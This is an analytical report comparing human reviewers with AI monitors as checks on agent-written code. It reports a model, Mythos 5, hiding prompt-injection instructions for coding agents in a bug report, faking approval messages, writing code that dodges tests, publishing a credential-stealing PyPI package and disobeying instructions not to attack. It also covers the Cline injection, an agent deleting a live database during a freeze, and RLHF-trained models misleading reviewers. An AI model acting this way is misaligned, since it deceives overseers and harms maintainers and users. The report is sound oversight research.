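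Training does little to stop people from being tricked. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They found that training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, followed about 14,000 employees of one company for fifteen months. It found that the usual kind of training, which appears when someone falls for a simulated message, could make people more likely to fall for the next one.

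An attacker can also clone the voice of someone the reviewer knows. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The success rate of live video fakes is harder to measure, but they have worked at least once. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes. The employee had at first suspected the email that led to the call.

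None of these people were reviewing code. A merge reviewer can check the change itself, whatever anyone claims about it, as Demir did, whereas the Arup employee had nothing to inspect except the people on the screen. Phishing rates are therefore more relevant to reviewers who approve on trust than to those who read the code, although reviewers who read the code may still face arguments that bad code is good. Reviewers who rely on trust would benefit more from confirming requests through a separate channel than from learning to spot a fake voice.

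### One trick and many reviewers

The usual argument for human reviewers is that an attacker has to deceive each person separately, while a trick that works on a model works on every copy of it. The attacker can easily try the same trick on many reviewers, but any one of them can raise the alarm.

People who are deceived separately can still fail together, because some messages fool more people than others. In the UC San Diego trial, 1.8% of recipients clicked a link to update their email password, while 30.8% clicked one about a change to the holiday policy. Suppose two employees receive the same message, equally likely to be either of these, and decide separately whether to click. Both would click 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% if their failures were independent, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 1.8. This is another example of Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty.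 An attacker who knows which message works better will send only that one, and both employees will then click 9.5% of the time.

Repeated attempts also wear people down. About 10% of the UC San Diego employees clicked a link in the first month, but by the eighth month more than half had clicked at least one.

Whether having more reviewers to target helps an attacker depends on how many approvals the attack needs. If a story fools each reviewer 12% of the time, independently, and any one of ten reviewers can approve a change alone, the attacker has a 72% chance of fooling at least one. If two named reviewers must both approve the change, the chance of fooling both is 1.4%.

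The alarm works against the attacker only if people who see through the trick report it. Suppose an attacker approaches one reviewer after another with the same story. Each approves with probability s, reports the attempt with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. If there are plenty of reviewers, the chance that the attacker gets an approval before anyone reports is

s / (s + r)

If 30% of reviewers approve and 10% report the attempt, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. If 60% report it, this falls to 33%. Once there are enough reviewers, adding more makes no difference, so a company would do better to make reporting easy. A study by Lain and colleagues suggests this can work. Employees who were given a button for reporting suspicious emails sent reports fast enough to detect new phishing campaigns, and they kept using the button throughout the trial.

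Demir was a persistent reporter in this sense. Many people who spot a suspicious pull request in someone else's project would probably move on.

### One attack and every copy

Two copies of a model do not always respond alike to the same text, because their answers are partly random. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 received identical notes telling it not to attack and disobeyed them in only 3 of 25 trials. If hostile instructions fooled a monitor that rarely, most copies would resist any one attempt.

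The same formula applies to monitors, and at first sight it favours them, because a monitor that isn't fooled normally flags the change, while a person may do nothing. If a trick fools a monitor 30% of the time and the monitor flags the change the other 70%, the attacker gets through before the first flag 30% of the time, compared with 75% for the people above. This assumes that someone acts on the flag.

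But an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the monitor may start with s close to 1 at every company that uses that monitor in a similar way. An attacker who practises on people risks being reported each time, and a story that fools one engineer may not fool the next.

Real cases of attacks spreading across many machines are less clear-cut than the argument suggests. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline that installed unwanted software with full system access on thousands of machines. It began with a prompt injection, meaning text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's, aimed at an AI workflow that sorted incoming bug reports. Fooling one copy of a model in the right place was enough, because the software Cline distributes then spread the damage. A deceived human maintainer can do as much harm, as nearly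 happened with XZ Utils.

Automation without a learned model can also repeat one mistake many times. In another of AISI's runs, code that Mythos 5 planted ran in at least 53 containers belonging to GitHub's automatic update service, but AISI found no sign that it escaped from them. Gooding contrasts the refused pull request with a separate Anthropic test in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems without anyone having to approve it, and it stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it.

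Copies of an AI monitor do have one advantage over people, because a fix can reach all of them. When a developer finds a trick that works, it can train the next version to resist it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection. No training programme has done anything similar for people's resistance to phishing. But the fix comes only after someone has discovered the trick, and until then every copy is exposed.

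So the argument is strongest against an attacker who has prepared in private and whose trick nobody has discovered yet. A monitor may well be harder than a person to deceive with tricks that are already known or that an attacker has to try out in the open.

### Attacking both at once

An attacker can target human and AI checkers at the same time. While Mythos 5 was arguing with Demir, it also had instructions for the maintainer's AI coding tools hidden in a bug report. The instructions were invisible on the normal web page but readable by coding agents, and they addressed three widely used agents by name. Mythos 5 also left a false message telling other AI agents that the malicious change had already been approved. One version of its malicious code was designed not to run during automated tests.

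Jia Tan had done something similar by hand. In 2023 the account asked the operators of an automated testing service to change how it tested XZ Utils, and they agreed. The change apparently made the service less likely to find the backdoor.

If a change has to pass both a monitor and a human reviewer, and each needs a separate trick, the attacker has to succeed twice. A trick that works on the monitor 60% of the time and another that works on the reviewer 30% of the time would together succeed 18% of the time. But the reviewer may see that the monitor has approved the change. If that raises the reviewer's chance of approving to 50%, the same two tricks succeed 30% of the time.

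Attackers can also reach a reviewer through the reviewer's own tools. Demir turned to Claude after two strangers had made him doubt himself. If the hidden instructions had worked on Claude, it might have told him that the code was safe, giving him a third opinion that contradicted his own. He had also run the code himself, so he had evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Running it was risky because it briefly let the agent run commands inside his isolated environment, but the agent got no further and took no credentials.

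## Can AI persuade reviewers that bad work is good?

The false identities and the pressure on Demir failed partly because he could run the code and see what it did. A reviewer has a harder job when the bad work itself looks good. Training can produce such work without anyone intending to deceive, because a model that learns from people's approval tends to stop making the errors they notice but keep making the ones they overlook. An AI system can also argue for its work during the review.

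### Errors that survive human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The ratings depend on whether an answer looks right, which usually, but not always, means that it is right.

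Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two models, each with 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

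Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers the first model gave before and after training, and ten engineering and computer science students judged programs the second model wrote before and after training. They did not know which version they were seeing. Readers had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

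| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

Approval rose although the models barely improved. In the first row, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained model's wrong answers were more convincing on the same questions. Random guessing would have led readers to approve about half of those answers.

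The reviewers were not getting lazy. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

On the passages, the original model often contradicted itself or invented evidence irrelevant to its answer, while the trained model invented relevant statistics and argued consistently. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and its wrong programs could pass every test they wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58%, but its error was much easier to find.

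The programming result tests human approval only indirectly. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had each written only two or three simple tests. The result therefore shows what happens when a model learns to pass the checks a reviewer is likely to run.

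The passage task also gave readers only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. People without a time limit had established the correct answers, so people can find these errors when they have enough time. But false approvals still rose by 24 points with the reward model in the second row, which learned from people who had taken as long as they liked.

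When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the models to mislead people.

### Why a person then catches less of what the monitor misses

This kind of selection can make a human reviewer nearly useless as a backup, even if the reviewer and the monitor work in completely different ways. Suppose an agent makes 400 bad changes. Both the reviewer and the monitor would catch 100 of them, only the reviewer would catch another 100, only the monitor would catch another 100, and neither would catch the rest. The developer then trains the agent on human approval, which removes 90% of the bad changes that the reviewer would catch and none of the others.

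| Who would notice the fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Person and monitor | 100 | 10 |
| Person only | 100 | 10 |
| Monitor only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 |

Before training, the monitor passes 200 bad changes and the person catches 100 of them, a catch rate of 50% on the cases the monitor missed. After training, the monitor passes 110 and the person catches 10, or 9%. The rate falls only because the mix of faults has changed, as it does when an attacker chooses which changes to send. Both checkers are the same as before, and the coincident-failure ratio is still 1.

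The monitor is still useful here because it catches half of what the person misses. It would lose that value if it had learned what counts as good code from the same people's ratings, because it would then tend to overlook what they overlook. In the extreme case, the "monitor only" and "person only" rows would both be empty, because neither the monitor nor the person would catch anything the other missed.

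The example is more favorable than Wen's experiment in one way, because the agent ends up with 220 faults instead of 400. Wen's models made about as many errors as before, and the errors were harder to detect.

It is harsher in another way, because it assumes that the company's reviewer notices exactly what the raters noticed. An experienced engineer with an hour to spare may see faults that paid raters missed. Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different ability, so we don't know how much a more able reviewer would help. To catch what the raters missed, a reviewer has to differ from the people who trained the agent, as well as from the monitor.

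### What later work has added

*The Policy Cliff* offers a theoretical explanation of the result. If a reward reflects people's biases, the highest-scoring behaviour may be persuasive rather than correct, and training can make a model jump to that behaviour instead of drifting towards it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which models learn to agree with users. It identifies when biases in preference data carry through to a model's behaviour, and proposes ways to diagnose and reduce the effect.

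*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the same idea to invented references. According to the paper, an answer with fake references can't be distinguished from a properly sourced one until someone checks them, and raters usually skip that laborious step.

It is still unclear whether probes can detect misleading work. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that almost perfectly identifies flawed programs from Hubinger's model, which was trained to write bugs under a trigger condition. The probe did little better than guessing on their own model's errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions against concluding that such a model has no internal sign of its errors, because a probe trained on one kind of deception may not transfer to another.

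One proposed remedy is hindsight simulation (*RLHS*, 2025), in which people rate an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A rater who sees in the simulation that stolen sessions still work after a password reset would presumably be less impressed by tidy login code.

None of this work repeats Wen's human experiment on a leading 2026 model, so the size of the effect in current coding agents is unknown. But the incentive behind it exists wherever developers reward models for winning approval.

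### When the system argues for its answer

An agent that opens a pull request usually describes the change and can answer questions about it, but most of the evidence on how well AI systems argue comes from politics and quizzes.

AI now persuades people on political questions better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about eight points, even though they had chosen the issues, been paid to research them and stood to earn bonuses.

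AI's lead over people in persuasion is fairly recent. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it knew personal details about the participant, such as age and politics. In those debates, it was more persuasive 64% of the time, excluding ties. Salvi and colleagues first reported that the personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error.

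AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can produce. In the 2026 experiments, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

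*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 76,977 people and 19 models. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate (correlation 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with 16% on average. But lying did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

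Training can also strengthen persuasion directly. The 2025 experiments used a reward model to pick, from at least 12 replies, the one most likely to change someone's mind. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, about the same as a much larger commercial model's. Cheng and You likewise found in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning made even small models much more persuasive. An agent rewarded whenever someone approves its pull request might therefore learn to write more persuasive descriptions as well as to make its faults harder to notice.

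Policy opinions have no correct answers, so these experiments can't measure how often AI argues people into mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to quiz questions with two options. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

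People working alone answered 70% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders arguing for the wrong answer lowered accuracy only to 62%. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, deceptive arguments reduced accuracy from 75% to 58%.

### How much of this applies to a trained reviewer

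A merge reviewer should be harder to mislead than the quiz takers, who could not search the web, because the reviewer has the code and the logs and can run tests. But these resources help only if the reviewer runs a check that would expose the fault. Wen's students had some of the same advantages and still approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs.

A large number of claims is also a problem for reviewers who intend to check them. If an agent's explanation contains 37 claims and each takes two minutes to verify, checking them all takes over an hour. A reviewer might instead check five at random. If 11 of the 37 are false, those five checks have about an 85% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, such as a claim about what happens to old sessions, the chance is 14%. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a careless system than one hiding a particular fault.

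Expertise probably helps, but the political experiments are only modestly encouraging. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowing about housing policy is also different from being able to test a login system. The persuasive effect fell from about 13 points to two after five to ten months, but this helps little because a reviewer needs to be persuaded only until the code is merged.

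Reviewers may be better protected if they deal with the same AI repeatedly. After quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of its suggestions they followed fell from 73% to 61%. They showed no such loss of trust in human persuaders. A reviewer who works with one agent for months could learn the same caution, but only from deceptions that are discovered. If training has left the agent mainly with faults that people overlook, its record will look better than it is.

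There is little direct evidence about people who oversee AI. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) states that researchers have not yet studied this threat systematically. The eight specialists surveyed for the paper disagreed about which situations were most dangerous.

The closest experiment is in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), where 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. In one task, the adviser was a coding agent setting up a website, and its hidden goal was to get access to the user's entire home folder. The other tasks involved hiring, investing and choosing a business strategy. When the adviser had a hidden goal, people made the decision that served it 65% of the time.

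Participants would have made some of those decisions without any persuasion. In the investment task, for example, someone choosing at random among the three funds would pick the adviser's favourite a third of the time. The participants were also members of the public with nothing of their own at risk. Still, real users make decisions like granting a coding agent file access every day.

### Techniques that work on people and on models

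An argument that fools a human reviewer might also fool an AI monitor. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examines how AI agents influence each other and looks for techniques long known from research on people, such as citing an authority, flattering the other side, claiming that everyone does it, and getting agreement to a small request before making the real one.

Such techniques can work on language models. In 2025 Meincke and colleagues held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini in which they asked it to do things it was supposed to refuse, such as insult the user. Adding a classic persuasion technique raised compliance from about 33% to 72%. Wachowiak and colleagues also tested their deceptive advisers on other language models, in a wider set of 14 simulated situations. The advisers succeeded 35% of the time.

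A false claim of security approval could therefore persuade both the monitor and the person. But although both are vulnerable to the same techniques, they may not be persuaded by the same messages. Wachowiak and colleagues cite research in which models and people differed significantly over which messages were persuasive. An agent that refined its wording by testing it on a copy of the monitor might therefore become little better at persuading the human reviewer. None of these experiments tested the same messages about the same changes on both monitors and people, so it is unknown how often one message would persuade both.

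### When deception fails and opposing arguments help

People resist deceptive arguments more often than the average success rates of those arguments might suggest. When Claude argued for the wrong answer to a quiz question, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 89% when it argued for the right one. But people working alone got 30% of questions wrong, so many of those who chose the wrong answer would have done so anyway.

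Crude manipulation may even be counterproductive. Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). They told some versions of the model to use manipulative techniques, and gave others only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. On policy questions, the first kind used manipulative language in 30% of replies and the second in 9%, but both changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success.

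Compared with one-sided information cards, the model was most effective in a financial task and least effective in a health task. Akbulut and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a result in one field will hold in another, and the same caution applies to extending any of these figures to code review. Their findings also suggest that a monitor looking for manipulative wording would miss a good deal of successful persuasion.

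A second AI system can help by warning people about manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some participants a "warden", a model that read the conversation and privately warned them when the adviser seemed manipulative. Deceptive advisers succeeded 30% of the time with the warden, compared with 65% without it. In the task about file access, their success rate fell by 39 percentage points. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave useful protection even though it was a weaker model from the same family as the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash.

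The warnings also reduced the success of honest advisers by about nine points, partly because the warden sometimes wrongly flagged a fair discussion of trade-offs as steering. The deceptive advisers were instructed only to win over the person. An agent that also tried to get past the warden would be a harder test.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the collection of passages that Wen later used. Human judges who could not read the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that the system had verified, so the judges had some evidence they did not have to take on trust.

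In that experiment, one debater always had to defend the right answer, but a code review doesn't guarantee that anyone will. If the agent and its opponent share a blind spot about old sessions, neither will raise the problem, and the reviewer will hear them debate something else. Wen and colleagues observe that researchers have seldom tested whether methods of assisting human reviewers work on subtle, misleading errors. A warden can notice that an adviser is pushing too hard without knowing the right answer, but this doesn't help when the agent makes no argument and submits code with a fault that people tend to overlook.

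## Which parts of the reviewer's role could a different machine take over?

A company whose AI monitors tend to fail together has reason to want a check that doesn't fail along with them, but that check need not be a person. People get tired, defer to machines and fall for tricks. A machine that had none of these weaknesses and failed on different cases from the monitors might be a better choice.

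Ghanem considers this the strongest objection to the case for human oversight and concedes much of it. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, so its value lies in identifying which parts of the reviewer's role a machine could take over.

One version of the objection is that people share training too. Engineers read the same textbooks and copy the same idioms, and Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes. Ghanem replies that what matters is how far the reviewer's misses overlap with the agent's errors, not how far people's mistakes overlap with each other. Ghanem expects the reviewer's overlap with the agent to be smaller than the overlap between two related models, but adds that a company has to measure it. Measuring is important because the endoscopists caught only about half of an AI system's errors. A machine could also meet Ghanem's standard if its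 misses overlapped little with the agent's errors.

### Five candidates

The table compares five machine checks that a company could add instead of a human reviewer. The last column gives the kind of cost but not its size, which varies greatly between companies.

| Substitute | What it shares with the agent | What it covers | How it can fail or be compromised | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of another lineage | Public training data, and often tools and instructions | Any fault it can recognise | Poisoned public data; hostile text; attacks that work on several models | Running another model on every change |
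| Reader of internal activations | The model it reads, which may be the agent itself | Errors or deception that leave a trace inside the model | Unfamiliar kinds of error | Access to the model's internals; labelled examples |
| Deterministic checks | The test environment | Properties that someone has written as rules | Someone edits the rules; code behaves differently during tests | Writing and maintaining the rules |
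| Formal proof | The specification | Stated properties, in every case the proof covers | A wrong specification or wrong assumptions | Writing the specification and the proof |
| Hard limits on permissions | Nothing, if the agent can't change them | Damage from forbidden actions | Limits that are too loose; harmful use of permitted actions | Work the agent can no longer do alone |

These would perform differently on the login change, which lets a thirty-day session survive a password change. A monitor of another lineage might notice the fault, and in the earlier illustration such a monitor was about as useful as a person who catches half of what the others miss. But it probably learned from much of the same public code as the agent.

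A machine that reads the agent's internal activations could help if the agent planted the fault deliberately and its activations reflected that. If the agent never considered old sessions, there may be nothing to find. Gorbett and colleagues found that using activations reduced shared misses because the method was more accurate, not because its errors were more independent. They also trained a detector to find false statements among those that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

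A deterministic check can be much simpler. A test that logs in, changes the password and then tries the old session would catch this fault every time, regardless of any reassuring comment in the pull request. But someone has to think of writing it, and Ghanem concludes that such checks are weak in coverage rather than independence. The agent must also be unable to edit the test or the system that runs it. Jia Tan weakened the automated testing of XZ Utils by asking the people who ran it to change the settings.

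Formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, not only those someone tested. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its code does what its specification requires. The proof still depends on the specification and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code. An untrusted model could write such a proof, because a fixed program can check each step. But if the specification for the login system required only that sessions last thirty days, the faulty code would satisfy it and the proof would be valid.

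Hard limits on permissions restrict the damage the work can do, without judging the work itself. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived in a snapshot, and the vendor responded by separating development from production data, improving the ways to undo changes and adding a planning-only mode. Ghanem generalises this into an "action envelope", a set of reversible actions that an accountable person authorises in advance and the agent can then take at full speed. An envelope would not prevent the login fault, because editing the login code is the agent's job. But it could require the company to release the change to a few customers at first, which would limit the number of accounts at risk.

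Good deterministic checks also reduce how much a reviewer adds. Suppose the monitors miss 100 bad changes in a year. Forty break a rule that someone could write as a test, and the other 60 are wrong only because they aren't what the company wanted. A reviewer who catches 15% of each kind catches 15 changes. If the company first adds tests that catch all 40 in the first group, the reviewer catches only nine that the tests miss, and catching those nine requires knowing what the company wanted.

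### Machines working without people

In 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a competition to find and repair security flaws automatically. Ghanem notes that the rules prohibited human interaction while the systems ran. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for those.

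The systems repaired 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of the ones they found. (DARPA and Ghanem both describe the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but the counts don't fit.) A repair took 45 minutes on average. A competition task cost about $152, while companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

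This is strong evidence that people don't need to take part in every search for faults, and it is already more than a year old. But no human team worked on the same flaws under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that the machines would beat good reviewers.

The 54 is also a combined total, and all seven systems missed the same nine planted flaws. If the systems' misses were independent, a typical system found only about a quarter of the flaws. If individual systems did much better than that, their misses must have been correlated. DARPA's announcement does not give each system's count, so we can't tell whether they were.

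The organisers knew what counted as a flaw because they had planted it, but a company deciding how its own product should behave has no predetermined answer to check against.

### Deciding what the software should do

Ghanem argues that when machines do all the checking they can, three functions remain for people: authority over the specification, accountability and a last-resort power to halt. Knowledge of what the owner intended is a plausible fourth.

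The same test applies to each of the reviewer's functions. Suppose a company could buy a machine that caught more faults than a person does, and whose failures were as independent of the company's AI monitors' failures as a person's are. If the company would still need a person for a function, that function gives it a reason to keep human reviewers apart from the independence of their failures.

A machine may draft the specification, but the owner has to approve it. Even a machine that finds faults better than the reviewer needs someone to decide what counts as a fault. For example, one online service might end every session when a customer changes the password, while another might keep the customer's own phone logged in. The right choice depends on how the company weighs convenience against the risk of theft. Ghanem's argument is that the owner is entitled to make that choice, even though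 the owner may choose badly.

In practice, this authority covers only the choices that somebody notices. An agent that builds a login system makes many small decisions that nobody asked about, and specifying all of them would take an engineer about as much work as writing the code. A machine could help by listing the decisions that a request leaves open. An owner who sees the question "Should old sessions end when the password changes?" can answer it in seconds without reading any code.

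The person who decides the specification therefore doesn't have to be the one who approves the merge. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in each cycle of a system's operation, from a "human in command", who determines what the system does at a high level. Deciding the specification is closer to being in command. Claude Code users seem to exercise more of this authority before the agent starts than while it works, since they reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

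Some experimental evidence supports putting people at such points. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had the same language model carry out social science projects under two arrangements, 100 times each. In one, the model did everything from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of runs under the first arrangement and 16% under the second.

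The fixed code and the human approvals were introduced together, so the improvement can't all be attributed to people. In a further 80 runs, each seemed to help without the other. The approvers could also withhold publication, so they may have reduced failures partly by stopping bad projects rather than improving them. Of the projects with human approval, 35% still lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues did not record how the approvers spent their time or what they noticed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the approvers contributed a sense of purpose or just found more errors.

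### Knowing what the owner meant

A person may know things about a case that nobody has told the machine. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can correct the estimate. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code has a similar weakness, since many of its misses on real actions came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

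This contribution only partly passes the test, because a machine could also ask the patient about transfusions, or ask the engineer whether "clean up the PR" includes rewriting its history. The person keeps an advantage where asking is impractical, or where the owner has not yet decided what they want. In the second case, the owner still has to make a decision, so the contribution is again authority over the specification.

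The merge reviewer in the example pipeline may not know the owner's intentions well either. GitHub doesn't count approval from the engineer who asked Copilot for the change, so a colleague has to give it. That colleague brings an independent view but may not know what the engineer wanted. A company that wants both independence and knowledge of the intent would have to ask both people to review the change, or at least give the colleague the original request.

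### Answering for the result

A different machine also could not take over the reviewer's accountability under current rules. Ghanem points out that these rules make people and organisations responsible for the risks of AI systems, never the systems themselves. A country could change its law, but a more accurate machine would not by itself change it. Accountability can also prevent harm, because someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to take more care over it.

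But responsibility doesn't require a person to approve each change. The person who deploys an agent can answer for it, as Brandwine proposes, and so can an executive who sets its permissions. According to Crootof and colleagues, holding the human in the loop responsible may be legitimate if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A merge reviewer has the power to refuse a change, but one who gets a summary written by the agent and has fifty other changes to read that day lacks the information and the time.

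A company may still find it convenient to blame that reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Her job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and afterwards she faced a possible manslaughter charge.

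Crootof and colleagues describe a starker case, the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain with another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had switched it to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. A confusing display then left two helmsmen unaware of which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

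This problem could get worse as the monitors improve, because a reviewer has less chance of finding anything the monitors missed and less reason to refuse a change. The reviewer's signature may then do little except determine who takes the blame. Accountability therefore justifies having a responsible person, but it gives little reason to make that person the merge reviewer.

### Stopping the system from outside

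Ghanem's third function is the power to halt an AI system when every check inside it may have failed. If an attacker has poisoned the data that all the models learned from, a control that depends on none of those models may be the only one that still works.

A person can serve as the last resort because of failure diversity, meaning that whatever compromised the monitors has not compromised the person. A machine that fails differently from the monitors would have the same advantage. Ghanem accepts that an independent deterministic watchdog could trigger the halt, for example when an agent sends data to an unknown address. Someone must still be responsible for deciding to trust the watchdog and for choosing its thresholds, but that is a matter of authority and accountability rather than of noticing the danger. In the July 2026 incident, automated monitoring alerted the AI Security Institute's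 staff.

A person also needs good information to use this power well. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Elish uses the accident to show that the operators unfairly took the blame for a badly designed control room, but it also shows that a human override can defeat a working automatic safeguard.

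Letting people stop an agent would be safer than letting them switch off its safeguards. Stopping a coding agent usually just delays its work, but mistakenly stopping an agent that is defending a network during an attack could let the attacker in.

The right to stop a system for reasons other than a fault passes the test. A company may decide that it no longer wants an agent's work, even if the agent is doing what its specification requires. Even perfect fault-finding would not remove the need for that decision.

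### Other reasons for having a person

Correcting errors is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identify for a human in the loop. A person may also keep a system going or shut it down when it breaks, and may take responsibility for its decisions. The other six roles have less to do with catching faults:

- *Giving reasons.* People may accept a decision more readily if someone can explain it to them. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which legal decisions seemed less legitimate as AI's part in them grew, although the source of the data mattered far more.
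- *Respecting dignity.* Some people hold that a machine alone should never make a serious decision about a human being.
- *Slowing things down.* Requiring human approval for individual trades, for instance, would slow high-frequency trading.
- *Protecting jobs.* Here it matters little how well the person performs.
- *Standing in.* The person's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risk, whether or not it works.
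- *Linking the system to its users.* A customer may simply need someone to talk to.

For those who accept the argument from dignity, a machine clearly can't take over the reviewer's decision, because they object to a machine making it at all, however accurate it is. This matters for decisions about parole or dismissal, but hardly at all for a change to login code. Slowing things down doesn't require a human, since a compulsory delay would work as well as a slow reviewer.

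Job protection and standing in are both reasons to keep a human rather than use a different machine, but only because neither depends on how many faults the person finds. Both can be good reasons for a law. The Social Science Research Council reports that American unions see human-in-the-loop rules as vital protection against job losses, and that Washington State has passed a law requiring review by a physician. But a company that keeps a person for either reason shouldn't count that person as a safety measure without checking what they catch.

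### What European law will require

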